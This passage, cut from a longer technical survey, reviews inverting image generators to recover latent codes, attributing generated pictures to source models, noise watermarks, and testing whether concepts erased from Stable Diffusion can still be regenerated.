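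| FireFlow | Second-order steps at low cost | 26.98 | 0.104 |
| Plain fixed-point | Repeated substitution | 15.05 | 0.306 |
| AIDI | Accelerated fixed-point | 23.00 | 0.153 |
| ReNoise | Fixed-point with averaging | 22.97 | 0.116 |
| SelFix | Fixed-point, favouring straight paths | 28.29 | 0.074 |

Plain fixed-point iteration did worse than no refinement. To find out why, Kim and colleagues repeated the inversion from 16 random starting points. The results nearly satisfied the exact relation, but the distances between them were about ten times the remaining error. A small error at each step therefore doesn't identify a unique latent.

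SelFix, the paper's own method, extends the previous step in a straight line and looks for a solution near the resulting point. The pull towards that point fades over the iterations, so in theory the method still converges to an exact solution. Replacing the point with a random one lowered PSNR to 23.69 decibels. SelFix also averages successive updates. Without this averaging, PSNR fell to 16.77 decibels, so steadier convergence accounts for much of the gain. Favouring straight paths is a sensible way to reduce reconstruction error, but the path that produced a particular picture may not have been the straightest.

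Wang and colleagues also favour steady paths. They correct each velocity towards the running average, which requires no extra network evaluations. This raised RF-Solver from 29.17 to 30.72 decibels and FireFlow from 29.72 to 30.42. Their figure for unmodified RF-Solver is nearly 8 decibels above Kim and colleagues', although both groups used FLUX.1-dev and PIE-Bench. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable without the exact settings.

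RF-Inversion, an earlier method, takes more liberties with the path. *Prompt-Guided Dual Latent Steering for Inversion Problems* (2025) gives its modified velocity as

v(z) + γ(v(z | y) − v(z)),

where the second velocity leads towards a chosen noise sample y. A larger γ produces more typical noise. At γ = 1, however, the path leads to y whatever the picture was, so the endpoint carries no information about its origin. *SlerpFlow* (2026) is a more recent method that corrects the path along a sphere.

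These comparisons score reconstructions, usually for photo editing. None measures how far the recovered noise is from the noise known to have produced the picture. An auditor would need to repeat the comparisons on pictures generated from known noise, as Lipton and Tripathi did for GANs.

### Few-step models

Some models generate an image in one to four steps, and each step is so large that the simplest inversion fails badly. Using SDXL Turbo with a random sampler, Garibi and colleagues measured a reconstruction accuracy of 11.8 decibels with this method, 19.7 with nine extra refinement rounds per step, and 21.5 after also averaging the last estimates. Adding penalties to make the predicted noise look more Gaussian lowered accuracy to 18.4, and then adjusting the sampler's fresh noise raised it to 22.1. Like the penalties on StyleGAN codes, these penalties sacrifice some accuracy to make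 editing easier.

Accurate inversion methods are fast on models that generate images in few steps. GNRI inverts a picture in about 0.4 seconds on SDXL Turbo or the four-step version of FLUX. Direct gradient descent also becomes more practical, since 1,000 updates through four steps take 8,000 network runs instead of 100,000.

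## Checking that the code and the model are the ones that made the output

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the recovered code is the one the model used, or even that the model made the picture. For example, Wen and colleagues reproduced the PGAN faces described earlier almost perfectly from codes that were nearly as far from the true ones as unrelated codes would be.

### When a picture has only one code

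Aberdam and colleagues give conditions under which a generated picture has a unique code, whatever method the auditor uses to look for it. Their generator multiplies its input by a weight matrix at each layer. The hidden layers then apply ReLU, the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the last layer applies a function that can be undone, such as tanh. A unit is active if its output isn't zero. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels to zero. The conditions are:

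1. In the last hidden layer, the number of active units is less than half the spark of the output weights.
2. In each earlier hidden layer, the number of active units is less than half the spark of the next weight matrix. This must hold even if the matrix keeps only as many rows as the next layer has active units, whichever rows those are.
3. The first hidden layer has at least as many active units as the code has numbers, and any set of that many units gives enough independent equations to determine the code.

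The limit is half the spark because two different sets of activations can give the same output only if multiplying the weights by their difference gives zero. If each set has fewer active units than half the spark, the difference involves fewer columns than the spark, which is too few to cancel out.

The guarantee covers only codes that meet these limits, so another code with more active units could still produce the same picture. An auditor can get some idea of the risk by running a few thousand random codes through the generator and counting the active units at each layer.

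Counting active units can also show for certain that different codes produce the same picture. If the first hidden layer has fewer active units than the code has numbers, the code can change in some direction without affecting any of those units. If the change is small enough, the inactive units also stay at zero, so the picture stays exactly the same.

The spark itself is much harder to check. A layer with 128 units has more than 200 trillion sets of 10 columns to test. Trained weights can also have a very small spark. If two units feed the next layer in the same proportions, one can replace the other, so the spark is 2 and the theorem allows no active units.

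With random weights, the spark is almost certainly as large as the matrix permits, so checking the conditions only requires counting active units and output values. The number of active units must roughly double from each layer to the next, and the picture must have about twice as many values as the last hidden layer has active units. The small network that Aberdam and colleagues trained on digits, with layers of 20, 128, 392 and 784, has a suitable shape if about half its units are active. Creswell and Bharath's digit generator doesn't meet the conditions. Its code has 100 numbers, so its three hidden layers would need at least 100, 200 and 400 active units, and the picture would need 800 pixels but has only 784. A picture from that generator may still have a unique code, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the test on random networks described earlier, gradient descent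 recovered codes even when the hidden layer was too large for the theorem to apply.

### One layer and several

Lei and colleagues show that, for a single ReLU layer, the inputs that could have produced a given output form a convex region, so any point between two of them would produce the same output. With two layers, the region may not be convex, and a point halfway between two valid inputs may produce a different output.

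The hardness result for four-layer networks concerns the worst case. The proof turns 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a specially built network that outputs only two numbers. If the auditor knew which units were active, finding the code would only require solving linear equations, so the hard part is finding the pattern of active units. Image generators have thousands of outputs that help reveal this pattern, so the proof doesn't show that inverting them is hard.

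| Result | What it assumes | Whether a real generator qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Unique code for a ReLU network (Aberdam and colleagues) | Few enough active units for the spark of each matrix | Active units are easy to count, but the spark is usually impractical to compute |
| Exact recovery with ReLU (Lei and colleagues) | Independent Gaussian weights, and each layer at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before | Trained weights are not independent, and many generators narrow near the end |
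| Approximate recovery from a noisy picture (Lei and colleagues) | The same kind of weights, layers at least 5 times as wide, and small enough noise | Even fewer generators are wide enough |
| Exact recovery with leaky ReLU (Lei and colleagues) | Independent columns in every weight matrix | Possible only if no layer is narrower than the one before |

The guarantee for random ReLU weights also depends on the size of the code. At 2.1 times the width, a layer with 100 inputs has 210 units, of which about 105 are active on average. The number varies by about 7 from one code to another, so roughly 22 per cent of codes would activate fewer than 100 units and not be unique. For codes of 1,000 numbers, the share that would not be unique is between 1 and 2 per cent.

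None of these theorems covers a full diffusion model, which runs its network many times, so evidence about such models has to come from experiments.

### Why some searches agree and others do not

Lipton and Tripathi ran 1,000 searches on a picture their GAN had not made. The resulting codes were about 0.005 apart on average, while two random codes are about 8.2 apart. Without clipping, the average distance was still only 0.02.

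Rusanovsky and colleagues found the opposite in versions of Stable Diffusion that developers had modified to erase a concept. They looked for several seeds for the same target picture, using an unrelated photograph as the starting point each time. The procedure has three steps:

1. Encode the unrelated photograph and adjust the resulting latent until the image decoder reproduces that photograph.
2. Starting from there, adjust the latent until the decoder reproduces the target, using 3,000 steps of optimisation.
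3. Run diffusion inversion from the new latent to obtain a seed.

They obtained at least ten distinct seeds for each of five pictures per concept. The regenerated pictures differed slightly in blur, background texture and small details such as shirt buttons. The average cosine distance between seeds was 0.58 for Van Gogh paintings and 0.69 for pictures of tench, a fish, compared with about 1 for unrelated seeds. For one picture, the seeds were all about 152 units from the seed found by ordinary inversion.

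The table puts these distances on a common scale.

| Experiment | What is compared | Distance | As a share of the distance between unrelated codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton and Tripathi, DCGAN | Repeated recoveries of one picture | 0.005 | 0.06% |
| Wen and colleagues, PGAN | Recovered and true codes | 25 | 78%, if codes have 512 numbers |
| Rusanovsky and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | Seeds from new starting points and from ordinary inversion | 152 | 84% |

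The results are compatible because the experiments used different error tolerances for the picture. Suppose moving the code one unit in the direction that affects the output least changes the output by 0.05. An auditor who accepts an output error of 0.5 can't distinguish codes 10 units apart in that direction. Lowering the accepted error to 0.001 reduces that distance to 0.02 units. Lipton and Tripathi ran much longer searches on much shorter codes, while Rusanovsky and colleagues accepted visible differences. Traces of the starting photograph probably remained in directions that hardly affect the decoded picture.

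Rusanovsky and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to find distant seeds, and their targets were not pictures generated from a known seed. Their result shows that a close reconstruction can't identify the seed by itself, but it doesn't show how far ordinary inversion would land from the true seed of a generated picture.

### Planting known codes

An auditor can measure this directly by generating pictures from known codes and trying to recover them. Lipton and Tripathi's main experiment was a test of this kind. For an audit, it would work as follows:

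1. Draw at least 200 codes from the prior and generate pictures from them with the software's normal settings. Save the pictures in the same format as the picture under examination, including any compression.
2. Invert each picture without giving the search its true code, and don't start the search near that code.
3. Report the output error, and report the code error as ‖ẑ − z‖/√(2d). For a standard Gaussian prior, this is about 0 for a correct code and about 1 for an unrelated one.
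4. Repeat each search from at least ten starting points and report the average distance between the recovered codes on the same scale.
5. Run the same searches on the real target and compare its output error and spread with those of the planted pictures.

If both errors are low on the planted pictures, the method recovers codes reliably under these conditions. If the output error is low but the code error is high, the method can reproduce a picture but can't identify the code behind it. If the output error is high, the search has failed. (With compressed pictures, some error will remain even at the true code. The auditor can find out how much by regenerating the picture from that code.)

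Without planted codes, agreement between searches isn't enough to show that the recovered code is right, because all the searches may share a bias. With the L2 penalty in the earlier example, every search could settle on the same code of norm 5.6, with a spread close to zero, when the true norm was 11.3.

Even if an auditor recovers all 200 planted codes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). With 1,000 successes, as in Lipton and Tripathi's test, that upper limit falls to about 0.3 per cent.

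If the auditor wants activations, the test should compare those too. Aberdam and colleagues feed each recovered code back through their digit generator and report the error at every layer. For a diffusion model, it also helps to repeat the test with a wrong prompt or guidance scale, to see how much the recovered seed depends on settings the auditor guessed.

### Deciding which model made a picture

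Attribution means deciding whether a particular model made a picture. It only requires that the right model can reproduce the picture better than other models can, so the true code isn't necessary.

Albright and McCloskey (2019), in *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion*, invert every candidate generator on the same picture and choose the one with the lowest squared error. For two candidates with lowest errors L₁ and L₂, they measure the margin as

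S = (L₂ − L₁)/(L₂ + L₁).

Errors of 0.002 and 0.010 give a score of 0.67 in favour of the first candidate, while equal errors give 0. In the main test, which used 1,500 faces from three GANs, the method correctly attributed every face from two of the GANs and 95 per cent of those from ProGAN (also called PGAN). ProGAN was the hardest to invert, so some of its wrong attributions may be due to failed searches.

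Another experiment tested how similar two generators can be before the method fails, using small generators of handwritten digits. Attribution was nearly perfect when one generator had trained on odd digits and the other on even digits. It was less accurate when both had trained on the same digits in a different order. When only the random starting weights differed, the method still attributed more than 70 per cent of the pictures with very high confidence.

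Choosing the candidate with the lowest error only works if the true source is among the candidates, because one of them will always be chosen. A fairly good reconstruction is weak evidence by itself. The even-digit generator could produce a good approximation of a 9. Albright and McCloskey also cite earlier work in which generators with random, untrained weights produced blurry versions of real pictures.

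*Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, RONAN, that does not need a full list of candidates. RONAN inverts 100 of the model's own pictures and uses the losses to set a threshold. It attributes a new picture to the model if the picture's loss is below the threshold. Simple pictures are easier to reconstruct than complicated ones, so RONAN first divides each loss by the loss from an unrelated reference model. In one example with Stable Diffusion 2.0, a generated dog had a loss of 0.0005 and a reference loss of 0.022, a ratio of 0.02. A photograph of a dog had a loss of 0.0078 and a reference loss of 0.029, a ratio of 0.27.

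RONAN correctly identified 95.7 per cent of the models' own pictures on average, with a false positive rate of about 5 per cent. The false positive rate was higher for some models. For a consistency model, a fast relative of diffusion models, RONAN wrongly attributed to the model 24 of 100 photographs from its training set and 11 of 100 photographs from outside it. An artist whose work was in the training set might therefore face a higher risk of a false accusation. The test on Stable Diffusion used only 20 generated pictures and 20 photographs. RONAN wrongly attributed three of the photographs to the model, which is consistent with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent.

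RONAN's formula sets the threshold about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean loss. If the losses followed a bell curve, RONAN would reject fewer than one in a thousand of a model's own pictures, but it rejected about 4 in 100. An auditor should therefore measure the error rates on fresh pictures rather than rely on the formula.

### Inverting only the image decoder

Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) later tested RONAN on larger models, versions of Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky, in *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*. Its accuracy was around 50 per cent, no better than guessing, because it accepted nearly every picture. Wang and colleagues attributed this to random starting points that were too far from the right latent.

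LatentTracer inverts only the decoder that turns the final latent into pixels, so it does not use the prompt, the seed or the sampler. It starts from the encoder's estimate and runs 100 steps of optimisation, which takes about 22 seconds, compared with 88 from a random start. Its average accuracy was 93.4 per cent in telling a model's own images from those of other models, and 97.9 per cent in telling them from real photographs.

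LatentTracer's false positive rate varied a lot between pairs of models. It wrongly attributed none of 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to version 2, but 55 of 500 from version 2 to version 1.5. When version 1.4 was the suspect, the rate averaged 12.7 per cent across four other models. At that rate, if only 10 of 1,000 pictures came from version 1.4, LatentTracer would flag about 10 correctly and about 126 wrongly. The tests used equal numbers of pictures from each source, so their accuracy figures overstate how reliable a positive result would be in a large search.

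A more basic problem is that LatentTracer can't distinguish two models that share an autoencoder, because inverting the same decoder gives the same loss. Wang, Sehwag and colleagues excluded such pairs, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They did distinguish Stable Diffusion 2 from a fine-tuned version of 1.1 with 98.0 per cent accuracy, but those models come from different families. If a company fine-tunes its model without changing the decoder, LatentTracer can't tell whether the model made a picture before or after the change.

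RONAN, which inverts the whole generator, may be better at telling closely related models apart. It was 96.5 per cent accurate at distinguishing a DCGAN from another trained on 90 per cent of the same pictures. But both models were small and trained separately, so this is weak evidence about how well it would distinguish a model from a fine-tuned copy.

### Compression and later tests

Compression changes a generated picture, so even the model that produced it can no longer match it exactly. Albright and McCloskey found that attribution between two generators of digit images got gradually worse as JPEG compression increased, but was still well above chance at quality 50. Wang, Sehwag and colleagues tested LatentTracer on edited pictures, with Stable Diffusion 2 as the suspected source and version 1.5 as the alternative.

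| Change to the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 95.2% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 90.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 89.3% |
| Contrast increased by half | 79.8% |
| Gaussian blur, strongest setting | 78.4% |

This pair was one of the easiest, with no false positives on clean pictures. If editing added none, an accuracy of 89.3 per cent would mean missing about 21 per cent of the suspect model's pictures, and 78.4 per cent would mean missing about 43 per cent. Results may be worse for harder pairs.

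*AEDR* (2025) argues that the complexity of a picture biases a single loss, which is the problem RONAN's reference model addresses. *AEDR* instead passes the picture through the autoencoder twice and compares the losses. If the model made the picture, the two losses should be nearly equal. If it didn't, the first loss should be higher, because the first pass brings the picture closer to what the decoder can produce. *AEDR* also reports losses on the order of 10⁻⁴ for Stable Diffusion 2 and 10⁻⁵ for FLUX, so a threshold set for one model won't suit the other.

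*Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) studies models that generate a picture piece by piece, as language models generate text. The existing methods it tested quickly failed after common edits such as compression and resizing. The paper's own method was more reliable, and fine-tuning its inverse on edited pictures improved it further. An auditor can do this fine-tuning without altering the generator. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) still uses LatentTracer as a baseline, but the released software supported only two of the generators in the paper's benchmark, and the others needed code changes.

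### Marks in the starting noise

A company can make attribution easier by putting a hidden pattern in the starting noise. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) does this for diffusion models. To check a picture, the company runs DDIM inversion and looks for the pattern in the recovered noise. The paper reports that inversion is accurate enough for this even without the prompt. *METR* (2024) extends the method to many distinct messages, so a company could mark each user's pictures differently.

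A mark can still be detected when errors make the recovered seed useless for other purposes, because detection adds up weak evidence from many numbers. If the pattern covers 1,000 entries of the noise and the recovered entries have a correlation of only 0.3 with the original ones, the match would still be about 0.3 × √1,000, or 9.5, standard deviations above what chance would produce. The similarity between Rusanovsky and colleagues' distant seeds for the tench pictures is about that low.

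A mark can still tolerate only so much error. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark for image watermarks, notes that Tree-Ring's robustness depends on the accuracy of DDIM inversion. It also cites findings that adding noise to a picture and regenerating it with a diffusion model or a VAE can remove some watermarks. A picture without a mark may therefore still have come from the company's model.

Finding a watermark doesn't prove which weights made the picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that different models can use the same watermark and that someone can steal one. The watermark also has to be in the noise before generation, so this check doesn't work on pictures from a company that didn't use one.

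## Testing whether an erased concept remains in an image model

An auditor may need to know which pictures a model could still make, especially after its developer claims to have removed a concept. Concept erasure changes a trained image model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or person. ESD, one of the first methods, retrains some layers so that a forbidden prompt has the effect of a neutral one. UCE edits the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. AdvUnlearn and STEREO also train the model to resist prompts that an attacker has optimised to bring the concept back.

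If an erased model responds to "a photo of a church" with an empty field, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or only the link between churches and the word. More prompts can't show which, because every prompt depends on a link between words and churches. Inversion lets the auditor start from a picture of a church and search for starting noise that the erased model would turn into that picture.

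### Looking for a likely code

Rusanovsky and colleagues began this line of work in 2024. They reasoned that a properly erased model should have no latent code that is likely under the prior and also produces a good picture of the concept. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each picture, they recovered a code using ReNoise and a caption, then ran the erased model from that code. Mean reconstruction accuracy was at least 25 decibels for every combination they tested.

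To judge how likely the codes were, they computed the negative logarithm of each code's density under the Gaussian prior. They did this for pictures of the erased concept, for ordinary reference photographs and for codes drawn at random. They then compared these collections of values using the earth mover's distance (EMD), which measures how far the values in one collection would have to move to match another. Their relative distance is

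EMD(concept, random) / EMD(reference, random).

A value of 1 means the concept's codes are as close to random codes as the reference codes are. Successful erasure should give a much higher value, such as the 43 in a constructed example. Among the erasure methods tested, the highest value was 2.49, when ESD was used to erase parachutes.

The Gaussian density of a code depends only on its norm, so this likelihood test measures only the norm. Rusanovsky and colleagues recognise that a high density is not enough, because Stable Diffusion makes a poor picture from the code of all zeros. Their relative distance therefore also counts codes much shorter than random ones as distant. It still can't detect a picture hidden in a code of normal length, such as the normalised photograph described earlier.

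They ran the same test on the original Stable Diffusion, before any erasure. The table compares it with the range across the erased models.

| Concept | Accuracy, original (dB) | Accuracy, erased (dB) | Relative distance, original | Relative distance, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.2 | 34.1–34.3 | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |
| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.3–32.5 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
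| Garbage truck | 29.0 | 28.9–29.0 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Church | 28.7 | 28.7–28.8 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.6 | 27.3–27.6 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

(The 2.43 for parachutes is the case for which their main text gives 2.49.)

Erasure hardly changed the accuracy of the reconstructions. We would expect this result if the concepts were still in the models, but also if the test measured only how well Stable Diffusion reconstructs pictures in general.

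The relative distance can also fall because an edit has disturbed the codes of all kinds of pictures. After EraseDiff erased nudity, the distance between the concept's codes and random ones was more than five times as large as in the original model, but the distance for the reference photographs was almost 14 times as large, so the ratio fell from 1.37 to 0.54. An auditor who saw only the ratio would wrongly think that the concept had become easier to reach.

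### False positives from a random network

Xiang and colleagues removed text from the test by inverting with an empty prompt. Plain DDIM inversion is less accurate without a prompt, so at each step their method, TINA, uses 25 rounds of gradient descent to find a latent that satisfies the exact DDIM relation.

They then tried inversion on a network of the same design with random weights, as a negative control. This network can't contain any concept because it hasn't been trained on any pictures. They inverted 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of one celebrity, and counted how often a classifier recognised the style or the face in the regenerated picture.

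| Method | Van Gogh's style | Celebrity's face |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, starting from a noisy copy of the picture | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+, which adds an energy constraint | 0% | 0% |

Every success in this table is a false positive. Solving each step more accurately made false positives more common, because it improved the reconstruction without adding any information to the network.

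An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network always predicts zero noise. The DDIM relation then reduces to multiplying the latent by a constant at each step, and the code at the end is

z_T = √α_T z₀.

If a network's predictions were all zero, inversion would only scale down the numbers in the compressed picture. Generation would scale them back up and return the picture perfectly, with no contribution from the network. A random network's predictions won't all be zero, but Xiang and colleagues observed a similar collapse in one. The squared norm of the latent, which they call its energy, should rise towards that of Gaussian noise during inversion, but in the random network it fell.

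### The energy constraint

The constraint in TINA+ follows from the noising formula given earlier, z_t = √α_t z₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε. Squaring the length of z_t gives

‖z_t‖² = α_t‖z₀‖² + 2√(α_t(1 − α_t)) z₀·ε + (1 − α_t)‖ε‖².

The middle term averages zero, because each entry of ε is as likely to be positive as negative. The average of ‖ε‖² is D, the number of entries in the latent. The expected energy is therefore

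m = α_t‖z₀‖² + (1 − α_t)D.

For the variance, z₀·ε has variance ‖z₀‖², and ‖ε‖² has variance 2D. The two are uncorrelated, because reversing the sign of ε reverses the first and leaves the second unchanged. Multiplying each variance by the square of its coefficient and adding the results gives

v = 4α_t(1 − α_t)‖z₀‖² + 2(1 − α_t)²D.

The score r = (‖z_t‖² − m)/√v then measures how many standard deviations the observed energy is from its expected value. TINA+ adds the penalty

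max(0, −r − 10)²

to the quantity that it minimises at each step. The penalty is zero unless the energy is more than 10 standard deviations too low. Xiang and colleagues left the other side free because the false reconstructions had too little energy.

Suppose D is 16,384, as in Stable Diffusion, α_t is 0.5, and both the picture and the latent have an energy of 12,000. The expected energy is 6,000 + 8,192 = 14,192. The variance is 12,000 + 8,192 = 20,192, which makes the standard deviation about 142. The score is therefore (12,000 − 14,192)/142, or about −15.4, and the penalty is about 29. (The network that always predicts zero would have an energy of only 6,000 at this step and a score of about −58.)

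The norm of this latent is about 110, but it should be about 119. A ball constraint with the usual radius of √D = 128 would accept it, and an L2 penalty would encourage the collapse. The sphere and the chi penalty prevent short codes, but they apply to the starting noise, whereas TINA+ checks the latents along most of the path.

With a tolerance of 10, a latent at the last step can have a norm as low as about 121 without incurring a penalty, though a random code would almost never be that short. TINA+ therefore rules out collapsed paths but doesn't guarantee a typical code. Like the likelihood test of Rusanovsky and colleagues, it measures only length and ignores any pattern in the numbers.

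### Results on erased models

Xiang and colleagues generated the target pictures with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, inverted them on the erased models, and ran those models from the recovered noise with an empty prompt. They compared TINA+ with five attacks that search for a prompt that restores the concept. The table gives averages over eight erasure methods, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. Of the five prompt attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk had the best average on each of these concepts.

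| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 49.8% (4–98%) | 89.5% (78–94%) |
| Parachute | 56.8% (6–100%) | 88.5% (80–94%) |
| Garbage truck | 39.3% (6–100%) | 79.3% (66–90%) |
| Tench | 32.3% (2–100%) | 75.0% (64–82%) |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9% (0–88%) | 66.8% (46–74%) |

For Van Gogh's style, TINA+ scored lowest against STEREO, at 46 per cent, but all five prompt attacks scored zero against that defence. Prompt attacks sometimes did better against weaker defences. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, which has a different architecture. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt. Ordinary prompts then produced none in 50 attempts, while TINA+ regenerated them in 42 of 50.

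Xiang and colleagues conclude that current erasure methods often hide a concept by cutting its link to the text, without removing the visual knowledge. The prompt attacks support part of this conclusion, since their success depends heavily on the erasure method. TINA+ scores vary much less across methods, which could mean either that all eight leave the visual knowledge largely intact or that the scores depend mainly on the picture the auditor supplies.

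In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) inverted pictures of ten kinds of object, such as ships and horses, using either the erased model itself or the original Stable Diffusion. An auditor or attacker without the erased model's weights might use the original as a substitute. In both cases, the erased model then generated images from the recovered noise. The table shows how often a detector found the object, with an empty prompt in both inversion columns.

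| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt naming the object | Code from the erased model | Code from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 92.9% | 57.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% |

For UCE, the results were almost the same whichever model supplied the code. This is probably because UCE changes only weights that process the prompt, so the edited model may behave much like the original when the prompt is empty. If so, this is good evidence that UCE leaves intact the parts of the model that draw the object. ESD and Receler responded less often to the original model's codes, so their edits must affect generation even without a prompt.

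### Whether the picture comes from the code

These results would be more convincing if the code were too small to hold the picture. A BigGAN code has 128 numbers, so the weights must supply nearly all the detail. In Stable Diffusion the code is the starting noise, which has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture. If a network's predictions vary smoothly with its input, DDIM sampling with very small steps is invertible, so every compressed picture has exactly one code for a given prompt, whatever the network has learned. Finding a code that regenerates a church is therefore almost no evidence that the model's weights contain information about what churches look like.

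Evidence that a concept remains must come from where the code lies in the latent space, but a likely code doesn't always mean a likely picture. Suppose one toy generator multiplies its code by 10 and another leaves it unchanged. The first needs a code of 0.1 to produce the output 1, and the second needs a code of 1. The code 0.1 has the higher density under a standard Gaussian. But the first generator spreads its outputs over a range ten times as wide, so its density at the output 1 is 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the second. An auditor would have to correct for this stretching in all 16,384 dimensions to calculate how probable a picture of a church is under an erased model, but Rusanovsky and colleagues compare only the densities of the codes.

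Weng and colleagues write that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". They propose a defence that, early in generation, uses the model's attention maps to find the region of the latent associated with the erased object and replaces it with fresh noise. For latents recovered by inverting the erased model, this cut the detection rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD and from 94.9 to 54.4 per cent for UCE. The defence didn't change the model's weights, so most of the lost detections must have depended on the original values in that region. But changing the noise also changes the image in ordinary use, so the experiment doesn't show that the latent contained the whole object.

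Xiang and colleagues looked for signs that the model itself contributes. They recovered 50 codes for each of four objects and plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. The codes did not separate by object, but the activations they produced in the erased models did. This is weak evidence, because a two-dimensional plot can miss patterns in codes of 16,384 numbers each. Each object's activations also came from a different model, the one with that object erased, so some of the separation may reflect differences between the four models. Running all 200 codes through the same model would remove that problem.

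### A better negative control

The zeros for TINA+ on the random network rule out one error, in which the latent collapses and encodes the picture itself, so that even a network that has learned nothing can reproduce it. With only 50 pictures per concept, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Xiang and colleagues also designed the constraint after seeing this collapse, so its success on a random network is not surprising.

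A model trained on pictures of everything except churches would be a much harder test. It would have learned to remove noise from walls, windows and towers, and its latents would probably have normal energy throughout. The energy constraint would then have no effect, as Xiang and colleagues found with the original Stable Diffusion. If inversion could make this model produce a church from parts it had learned elsewhere, the result would look just like a remembered concept. Something similar happened on a small scale in the attribution experiments described earlier, where a generator trained only on even digits produced a good approximation of a 9.

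A successful inversion is stronger evidence that the concept remains if inversion rarely succeeds on a control model that never had the concept. Suppose inversion regenerates a church in 90 per cent of attempts on a model that has kept the concept. If it also does so in 85 per cent of attempts on the control, one success multiplies the odds that the concept remains by 90/85, or about 1.06. If it does so in only 10 per cent of attempts on the control, one success multiplies the odds by 9.

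Training a second Stable Diffusion without churches would be expensive, but an auditor could run the comparison on a small diffusion model with one category left out. A cheaper check is to invert pictures of something the model can't have learned, such as a logo designed after its training data was collected.

Rusanovsky and colleagues ran a related check in which they cut a church photograph into 8-by-8 patches and shuffled them. The erased model reconstructed the shuffled picture with an accuracy of 15 decibels, compared with about 26 for the intact photograph. The densities they report correspond to a norm of about 133 for the shuffled picture's code and 126 for the church's, while random codes have norms of 128 ± 0.7. Inversion therefore works less well on a very unnatural picture. But when they put the reconstructed patches back in order, one measure of similarity to the word "church"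 had fallen by only 10 per cent. A shuffled photograph is much stranger than a natural picture of an unfamiliar object, so this check can't replace a test on a model trained without the concept.

### Reachable codes and likely codes

Even if an erased model can generate a church from a particular noise code, ordinary users may never encounter that code. Most image software chooses the noise at random, and inversion finds a suitable code only because the auditor already has a target picture. The risk is greater in editing software, where a user can upload a picture, have the software invert it, and generate variations.

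One test in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searched over the starting noise without a picture of the target. On the first attempt, it recovered erased objects in 9 per cent of cases and artistic styles in none. The erasure methods and detectors differ from those in the TINA+ study, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap between 9 per cent and TINA+'s 75 to 90 per cent for objects suggests that much of inversion's success depends on having a target picture.

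Ordinary prompts are worth testing first. Shi and colleagues found that the erased model still generated the concept from a plain prompt in about a fifth of the cases they prepared. In 11 of the 78 combinations of concept and erasure method, the method suppressed the concept in too few cases for further study.

### Probing the activations

The main method of Shi and colleagues, SAE-Audit, needs no target picture. It requires the weights of both the original and the erased model, and works as follows:

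1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same pavement. Keep the cases in which the original model draws the cat and the erased model doesn't.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations at each of three chosen layers. This is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.
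3. At each layer, select ten features that respond strongly to the concept in the original model and much less in the erased one.
4. Average the difference between the cat and dog prompts on those features in the original model, and convert it into one fixed direction per layer.
5. Add these directions to the erased model's activations while it generates new scenes. As a control, assign the same values to other features chosen at random.

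They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it significantly more often than with the random features, by at least 20 percentage points. This happened in 40 of the 67 remaining combinations, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

The total of 40 is probably optimistic. It includes any combination that succeeded under either of two rules for choosing layers, which separately gave 22 and 37. Shi and colleagues had also seen some test results before they settled the method, so they describe these figures as exploratory. They later ran a new test, with the settings fixed in advance, on a model from which UCE had erased cats. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and in none of 48 with random ones, a difference too small to meet their 20-point margin. The exploratory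 figure for the same combination was 76 per cent.

A code recovered by inversion is specific to one image and can store its layout. SAE-Audit adds the same directions whatever the prompt or seed, so they can't contain the layout of each new scene. When a convincing cat appears in an unfamiliar scene, much of the information needed to draw it must come from the erased model's own weights. SAE-Audit is therefore better evidence than inversion that the model can still draw the erased concept.

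However, the added directions come from the original model and carry information about the concept, so they can produce it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore do not establish how much of the concept the erased model has retained and how much the directions supply. A model trained without cats would be a useful control too. If the same directions made that model draw a cat, the recovery would be weak evidence that the erased model had retained the concept.

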